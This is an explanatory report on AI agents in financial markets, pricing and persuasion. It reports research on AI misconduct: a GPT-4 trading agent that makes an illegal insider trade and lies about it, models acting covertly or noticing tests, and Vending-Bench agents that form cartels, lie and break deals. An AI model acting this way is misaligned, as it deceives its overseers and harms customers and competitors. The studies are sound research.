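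*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested earlier claims of success on two decades of data and more than 100 shares, and found that the advantage shrank sharply. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. All these tests used models that their makers have since replaced, so the results are weak evidence about what today's agents would earn, but they are a good reason to distrust a vendor that shows profits from only a few months and a few shares.

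### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

An agent that loses money slowly gives its owner time to switch it off. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no such luck in 2012, and its program was an old-fashioned one with no AI in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in an order of October 2013:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, which had told Power Peg when to stop. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
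2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. The new code reused an on-off marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. On the morning of August 1, before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
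4. When the market opened, customers' orders with the reused marker reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. With no working count, it kept sending new orders for shares that customers had already received.
5. Staff who were looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function then started on those as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, its system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC fined it $12 million.

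Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The water-heater maker would have the same weakness if it wrote its price ceiling only into the steel agent's prompt.

### The controls on automated orders

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. The European Union's requirements for algorithmic trading took effect in 2018 under a law known as MiFID II, and several of them require safeguards that Knight lacked.

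| | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order goes out | The broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size looks mistaken | The firm must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends |
| Emergency stop | The rule does not expressly mention one | The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately |
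| Monitoring | Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately | The firm must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Testing and review | The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year | The firm must test algorithms before use and assess its systems each year |

These controls apply whatever produced the order. Suppose the copper agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to buy 1,600 contracts instead of 16. At $10,000 a tonne, that is $400 million of copper, and a broker's automatic check should reject the order regardless of how the agent reasoned. The SEC's rule doesn't cover US futures, but the futures regulator also requires the firms that clear these trades to screen orders against limits. The EU definition of algorithmic trading covers any computer algorithm that sets the terms of orders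 with little or no human involvement, which is broad enough to include a language model.

The rules also make it easier to hold someone to account. The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate controls, so it did not have to prove that anyone intended the trades. Proving intent becomes a problem when the allegation is manipulation or fraud.

### A trading agent that hid its reasons

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, describes a trading agent that limits on order size would not have caught. The agent was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers told it that it was trading shares for an investment firm, which they had invented. It could look up prices, place trades and exchange messages with staff. It could also write down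 its reasoning where it had grounds to think nobody else would read it.

The researchers then put the agent under pressure. A manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the agent's own search for good trades failed, and a colleague forecast a weak market. Next, an employee gave the agent a tip about an unannounced merger. The messages made clear that trading on the tip would be illegal and that management would not approve.

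GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When the manager asked for its reasons, it left out the tip in about 90% of those cases and typically gave an innocent explanation, such as market trends. So about two-thirds of all runs ended with an illegal trade and a false account of it. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said it had not. The researchers had not told or trained it to deceive. Firm instructions against insider trading made the trade less common but did not eliminate it.

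The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so the rates do not predict how often a deployed agent would break the law. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Later tests have mostly used a wider range of situations. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that two newer models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, acted covertly in 13% and 8.7% of cases, for example by lying or hiding that they had broken a rule. Extra training on rules against deception cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.3%. However, the trained models remarked more often that they might be in a test, which could account for part of the improvement. The tasks were not mainly financial, so the rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

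Firms cannot assume that newer models have solved the problem either. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups.

An agent that misreports its reasons undermines the first of Bovens's three stages. A manager who asks the copper agent why it bought contracts the day before a price jump may get a plausible but false explanation. It would be better to compare the time of the order with the messages the agent had received, which the firm can do only if it keeps records of both.

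### When many agents react alike

A market could crash even if every agent in it obeyed the law and followed its mandate. This could happen through herding, when many traders make the same move at the same time. AI agents might be prone to herding because many of them rely on the same few models. A Robinhood customer, for example, chooses between two model suppliers.

A little arithmetic shows why similarity matters more than numbers. Suppose that n agents each place orders that vary from day to day by a typical amount s, and that the correlation between any two agents' orders is r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their combined order then varies by s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)). For 100 agents:

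- If their orders are unrelated, the combined order typically varies by 10s, because most purchases and sales cancel out.
- With a correlation of 0.3, it varies by about 55s.
- If the agents are identical, it varies by 100s.

Even a modest correlation therefore makes the market absorb more than five times as much one-sided trading. A falling price can then cause more selling, because agents with loss limits must sell when they reach those limits. If each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 2% grows to 4%. If those sales push the price down by 0.8% instead, the same initial fall grows to 10%.

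Traders can act alike without AI. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds often follow similar strategies with borrowed money in several government bond markets, and that their selling appears to have contributed to the rise in French bond yields in 2026. Errors can also spread through older programs that read the news. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered once the agency denied the story. A language model might detect such a hoax more often than a program that looks for keywords, but if one copy of the model missed it, the others probably would too.

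When AI agents herd, making similar trades at the same time, it is hard to hold any one firm accountable for the result. The Financial Policy Committee accepts that agents could put pressure on markets even when each works as intended, Business Quarter reports. If prices fell as a result, every firm could show from its logs that it had followed its own limits, and a regulator would have nobody obvious to penalise.

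### The Bank of England's speech at Sintra

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at that point from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in April 2026. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off.

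Breeden (2026) gave the speech *Agents of change* at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on June 30, 2026. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify swings in a stressed market, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She therefore wanted regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

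Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions", a common safeguard, is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

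In the questions afterwards, Breeden said that a human must nevertheless be responsible for the model, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*. The two statements are compatible because a head of trading can answer for the choice of an agent, its limits and its supervision without approving each order, just as a manager answers for human traders. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported Hall's 2024 warning that heads of trading would be responsible if AI strategies went wrong.

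The Bank has joined the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, in a simulation to learn how agents might behave together. BIS, which runs the simulation, calls it Project Logos. BIS's *Project Logos* describes an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to watch how each kind interprets information, divides its money and responds to constraints. They will then look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS also lists amplification under stress and possible interventions as subjects of study.

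Breeden hopes this work can also help test remedies, such as writing public policy goals into agents' objectives. Another is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. The project was still under way in mid-2026. It concerns how managers divide their portfolios, so it may reveal less about trading within a single day. An agent that recognises the market as artificial might also behave differently in a real one. Breeden raised this in her speech as a risk with AI models in general.

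### Reasons to expect less trouble

Automated decisions get closer scrutiny in financial markets than in most other parts of the economy. Brokers must check orders before they go out, and many firms must monitor their algorithms in real time. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Few firms let agents execute trades, so regulators have time to adapt. The Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, according to Business Quarter.

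AI agents may also herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their private information than people did and followed the crowd less. They could still herd when their instructions steered them towards maximising profit and following others was the profitable choice. The experiments tested whether traders copy others, so they do not rule out the danger that agents using the same model reach the same conclusion independently.

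If agents do reach different conclusions, they could make markets work better. When news of the mine strike arrives, the water-heater maker's agent may want to buy copper while a mining company's agent is willing to sell at the higher price. Each provides the other with liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* acknowledges that AI could make markets more efficient, but warns that firms could take increasingly similar positions. By November 2026 Hall was concerned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He also raised the possibility that they could collude.

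Differences in how trading agents behave may depend as much on their instructions as on their models, as they did in the car negotiations that Imas, Lee and Misra studied. Agents that share a model might therefore still act differently when they trade for firms with their own mandates, data and loss limits. If they trade for millions of retail customers who accept a broker's standard settings, they would probably act alike.

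## Can AI agents collude on price without being told to?

Competing firms can keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. In laboratory markets, AI agents told only to maximise profit often reach such prices. Researchers disagree about how often these prices result from collusion in the strict sense, and about how well they would hold up in a real market. US and EU competition law mainly forbids agreements, so a firm whose agent arrives at a high price on its own may not have broken the law.

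### When a high price holds

Suppose the water-heater maker has a single rival, and both firms let an AI agent set their price each week. If both charge a high price, each earns $30,000 a week. If they compete, each earns $20,000. A firm that undercuts while the other keeps its price high earns $42,000 that week, but the rival then drops its price for good and both earn $20,000 a week from then on.

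D is a firm's profit from undercutting, C its profit from colluding and N its profit from competing. The firm's patience, d, means the same as in the steel negotiation, except that the delay is a week instead of a round of bargaining.

1. Undercutting brings a single gain of D − C, or $12,000.
2. It then costs the firm C − N, or $10,000, in every later week. Today that stream of losses is worth $10,000 × d/(1 − d).
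3. The firm keeps the high price if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which works out as d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Here the threshold is 12/22, or about 0.55. A firm with a patience of 0.9 values the future loss at $90,000, so it keeps its price unchanged. A firm with a patience of 0.4 values the loss at about $6,700, so it takes the $12,000. Whether collusion holds therefore depends on the least patient firm, because a rival's patience does not make the threatened punishment matter more to that firm.

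The rival must also notice the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to rivals that detect undercutting only some of the time. If the chance of detection is one half, the threshold in this example rises from 0.55 to 0.71.

Money that arrives a week late loses little value, so most real firms would easily meet either threshold. But an AI agent works towards the goal in its prompt. If a sales manager tells it to maximise this month's profit, it may price like an impatient firm even if the owners are patient.

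### From learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known early demonstration of such collusion in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices and keeps a table of the long-run profit each seems to bring. Two such programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, though they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

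Such programs need very long training. Calvano and colleagues counted a program as having finished learning only when its choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Few firms could run that many experiments on real customers.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. No public record showed who had installed it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations priced. The study is still some of the best field evidence, though the software predates today's language models.

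Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also software. Each agent knew its own costs and saw past prices and its own sales. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

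The wording of the prompt made a large difference. One version included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, while the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first version set higher prices and earned profits close to what a monopolist would earn. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law.

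Fish and colleagues also tested whether worry about price wars kept prices up. They rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes on the need to avoid a price war, and its prices rose. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that agents built on the newer GPT-5.2 also price above the competitive level.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because agents might misjudge their market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion exists only if a seller that undercuts can expect punishment. To test for punishment, they copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, for example from 1.81 to 1.63. They then compared the rival's next prices in the original and the copy.

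Q-learning programs punished undercutting. When one cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as deep, and the undercutting lost money. Of nine pricing agents that ran on prompted language models, only one punished price cuts, which was GPT-5.2 in the set-up designed by Fish and colleagues. It matched the cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices.

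Several other agents seemed to follow rules of thumb. Their prices moved relative to the competitive level when Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, a change of unit that should make no difference to a seller that understands its market.

Tran and Yu then trained small language models against different rivals. Agents trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Some agents trained against a cheating rival learned to match its cuts. Both groups could earn the same cartel-like profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only agents trained against the cheating rival could defend those profits, and they did so in four of nine training runs.

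Customers pay the same overcharge whether or not incumbents punish price cuts. But if incumbents don't punish them, a newcomer can profit by undercutting, which may bring prices down without a regulator. The threat of punishment may deter the newcomer from trying. Lee and Park found in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) that an agent's stated reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion.

### Sellers that differ

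Most of these experiments paired an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors may use different software and have different goals and data. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, with ten runs for each. They used a version of the open DeepSeek-R1 model in a market where two competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 by |
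|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that considers only immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
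| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both reduced the overcharge, as the collusion condition predicts. A difference in model size did not reduce it, and the larger model tended to set a high price that the smaller one followed.

The figures for four and five sellers understate the overcharge, because Keppo and colleagues measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers should compete harder, and the same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.33 for four sellers and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the overcharge was about 23% with four sellers and 15% with five. Adding a fourth and fifth seller still helped customers, but collusion-like prices did not disappear.

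A check with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, also weakens the reassuring reading. Two patient agents set prices 57% above the competitive level. Prices were still 36% above it when the agents had unequal patience, and 42% above it when they had unequal data. The check used only five runs per condition.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers. The four models were cheap and did little or no step-by-step reasoning. Lee measured the share of the extra profit from perfect collusion that the sellers captured. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79%, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because they drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying.

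Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together captured 92%, more than either model did when playing only with its own copies. Four agents, one from each of the four companies, captured only 2%. With 20 runs per combination, most of the differences for particular mixtures could be due to chance, though the drop in the four-company market is better supported.

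Gemini agents always opened at $3.00, above the monopoly price of about $2.05, and prices tended to settle high in markets that included them. Yet Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market. Against DeepSeek, it charged an average of $1.85, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and won more customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. A court looking for the firm that gained most could therefore pick a follower whose agent had never raised the price.

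The same model can also behave differently depending on what the firm shows it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying pricing agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price each round kept prices high, and consumers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. Consumers got 95% when the agents saw summaries of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds.

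In a second market, where products differed, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the overcharge, and so did summarising the history. But hiding prices is not a reliable remedy. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's price with one that could not, and the second inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable.

### Trading programs that hold back

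Some experimental evidence also supports the possibility of collusion that Jonathan Hall raised at the Bank of England. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated Q-learning programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. A trader with such information profits by buying before the price rises, but large orders push the price up and reduce everyone's profit. If all the informed traders hold back, they earn more in total.

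The programs learned to trade less aggressively, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji traced to two causes. In calm markets, the programs punished a rival that traded too aggressively. In noisy markets, they stopped placing aggressive orders after some lost money by bad luck, and never learned that those orders would have made money on average.

Tran and Yu re-tested the result and found much more support for the second cause. Their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading. But when one trader deviated from this behavior, the others did not react and it made more money. In a calmer market the others reacted weakly, and deviating was still profitable. GPT-5.5, a language model prompted to trade in the same market, traded at close to the competitive level. The cartel-like trading in this experiment came mostly from a flaw in learning, which better training methods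 can remove.

### Vending-machine cartels

Agents that can message each other may go further and agree on prices explicitly. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. In a separate contest, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

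| Report | Model | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a price cartel, steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Lied and colluded, but refused to commit insurance fraud |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers |

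Futurism reported that in the February contest the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the Claude agent praised its own "pricing coordination". A repost of that story, *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, identifies the model as Opus 4.6. According to the headline, the agents were told to maximise profits "at all costs". Nobody told them to fix prices, but few firms would tell a human sales manager in writing to maximise profits at all costs.

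GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July 24 contest with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. News reports confused this result with another. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) said that Opus 5 won with a record $11,182 by lying and breaking deals, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gave the same figure in its account of the contest. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 earned that sum on average when it ran a machine alone.

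In its post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test, because the model clearly knew the customers were simulated and might behave differently with real ones. The company also speculates that Fable 5 refused the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect, regardless of how harmful they are. If so, price-fixing would be among the last kinds of misconduct an outsider noticed.

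The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* quotes similar proposals from other models. In a simulated auction, agents built on DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini suggested minimum asking prices to their competitors, and one DeepSeek agent wrote, "Avoid undercutting."

### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids anti-competitive agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Neither rule forbids parallel pricing by itself. Two petrol stations on the same road may match the prices on each other's signs, provided each decides alone.

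Suppose the water-heater maker and its rival buy pricing agents from different vendors. Each agent watches the other firm's website, and the two settle on a high price. Without further contact, there is probably no agreement to prosecute. That changes if the firms' managers agree to install the same agent because they expect it to keep prices up.

Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company needs to understand how its pricing technology works if it wants credit for a serious compliance programme.

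Firms may also share a vendor. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and received recommendations based on each other's data. On this theory, landlords can coordinate through a common adviser without speaking to one another.

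RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Under the settlement, the software may not use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only when the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor.

Keppo and colleagues see support for this approach in their experiment, where the overcharge fell from 22% to 7% when they hid one seller's past prices from the other. The experiment matches the RealPage case only loosely, because RealPage pooled private information that landlords could not otherwise see. A ban on pooling would do little where every seller posts its prices online.

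Competitors do not break the law merely by sharing a pricing-software vendor. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels, which remained free to set their own prices.

When agents message each other, the case is much closer to an ordinary cartel. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob could not lawfully email a rival to propose a minimum price, a firm should not expect its software to be allowed to. A price-fixing agreement is also illegal even if the parties break it, so undercutting like GPT-5.6 Sol's would not be a defence for a real firm.

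The law is less clear when no employee knew about the messages. A court would have to decide whether the agent's email counts as the firm's own act, and a criminal case would also require proof of intent. The EU's highest court ruled on a related problem in 2016, after the operator of Eturas, a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies, sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message did not by itself prove that they knew. If only an AI agent had read such a message, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew of it.

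### The new laws in California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The definition is not limited to private data, so it could include an AI agent used by several firms that reads rivals' public prices.

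AB 325 forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but using one is not illegal in itself. The law also forbids coercing someone into adopting the tool's recommended price, which could apply to a vendor that penalises customers for departing from its advice. It makes it easier to sue under California's competition statute, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to rule out that the firms acted independently.

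New York's law applies only to residential rents, but it goes further within that market. It took effect in December 2025 and covers software that collects data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the software's advice counts as having agreed not to compete, so a plaintiff does not need to prove a separate agreement between landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech.

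Both laws target tools that competitors share. They would do little about two firms that build or buy separate agents, have no contact with each other and still end up with high prices.

### How fragile is collusion in real markets?

This limit in the law would matter little if tacit collusion between AI agents nearly always collapsed outside the laboratory, and there are good reasons to expect that some of it would. In the experiments, costs stay fixed, demand is predictable and the same few sellers meet for hundreds of rounds. Real sellers face new competitors and changing costs, and may not know whether a rival cut its price to win customers or to clear old stock. Tran and Yu's finding that prompted agents rarely punish price cuts also suggests that many high prices would fall if a competitor kept undercutting them.

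Differences between firms are a less dependable safeguard. Lee found no general benefit from mixing models, and the GPT-5-mini agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment overcharged heavily even when they differed in patience or data. Firms can also remove such differences by buying the same software and market data, or by giving their agents the same long-term goal. The evidence from German petrol stations suggests that margins can rise in a real market once all local competitors automate their pricing.

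*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, holds that the law can tolerate tacit collusion between people because it is difficult and unstable, and that this reason disappears if agents find it easy. Opponents reply that the existing rules are flexible enough. Laboratory results show that agents can easily reach high prices under some conditions, but there is still little field evidence on how often language-model agents meet those conditions.

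In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three possible remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' work, the agents charged $1.73 on average, against a competitive price of $1.47. Adding a warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the price to $1.58. When the simulation instead deducted expected damages from an agent's profit, with the deduction growing as overcharging continued, the price fell to $1.51. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around $1.47 had the largest effect, lowering the two agents' average to $1.33.

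These results come from one model and seven runs per condition. Instructions not to collude may also work better on other models. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents dropped their prices almost to cost. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had.

In the collusion condition, damages reduce the profit from colluding. If the water-heater maker expected to lose $5,000 a week in damages while it colluded, its weekly profit from colluding would fall from $30,000 to $25,000, and the patience it needed to keep colluding would rise from 0.55 to 0.77. But the simulated damages in Garra's experiment applied to high prices alone, whereas under US and EU law, a customer who sues over a cartel must first show that the firms agreed or engaged in a concerted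 practice.

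## How well can AI systems change people's opinions?

When an AI agent campaigns for a firm, its effect on opinions is harder to observe than a signed contract or a posted price, so researchers measure it in experiments. After talking with an AI system for about ten minutes, people typically move several points on a 100-point scale of agreement, which is more than skilled human persuaders achieve in writing. Most of the effect fades within months, and outside paid studies few people agree to have such a conversation.

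### How researchers measure a change of mind

Suppose the water-heater maker wants to know whether its campaigning agent can turn people against the proposed efficiency rule. It could ask them how convincing they found the messages, but such ratings rarely match how far a message changes opinions, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a randomised experiment instead. For the water-heater rule, it would work like this:

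1. Each participant rates a statement, such as "The government should drop the proposed rule", from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree).
2. A computer assigns participants to two groups at random, so the groups start with similar opinions on average.
3. One group talks with an AI system that argues for the statement. The other, the control group, has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the statement again. If the first group now averages 58 and the control group 48, the effect is 10 points.
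5. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask both groups again to see how much of the difference is left.

The control group is necessary because people may change their answers for other reasons, such as having thought about the question for longer.

An effect of 10 points could mean that every participant moved by 10 points or that a fifth of them moved by 50, so it doesn't measure how many changed sides. To estimate how many votes a message might win, researchers also count how many people support the proposal in each group.

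### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In experiments later published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. The researchers then measured how much several changes would add to this effect.

| Change | Average gain | Limits of the gain |
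|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | Not reliable among models that developers had refined in their own ways |
| Extra training for persuasion | 2.3 points on open models | 0.6 points on developers' own models |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | Some other strategies, such as moral appeals, did worse than the basic instruction |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 points | No method added more than 1 point |

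For the extra training, the researchers taught a second model to predict from past conversations how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A firm therefore does not need the largest model to run a persuasive campaign.

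The small gain from personal data may surprise anyone who has read about political messages tailored to individuals. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage when it knew personal details about its opponent. But they mainly compared AI with human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with and without personal data, on far more people, so their estimate is a better guide to how much the data adds.

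The settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. A firm that accepts a vendor's update could therefore get an agent that is more persuasive but less accurate.

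The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A firm therefore gains little by asking its agent to lie, but it could still spread falsehoods by asking for as many facts as possible without checking them.

### Compared with advertisements and expert persuaders

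Opinions about well-known candidates might be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment of about 2,300 people, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters almost four points towards her in about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful.

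Lin and colleagues found larger effects from chatbots than earlier studies had typically found for video advertisements. Chen and colleagues compared the two directly on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found that chatbots did no better than real campaign advertisements. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to listen, build rapport and show compassion, and a similar approach did worse than a basic instruction in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

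Newer models are more persuasive than even trained human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in typed conversations. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

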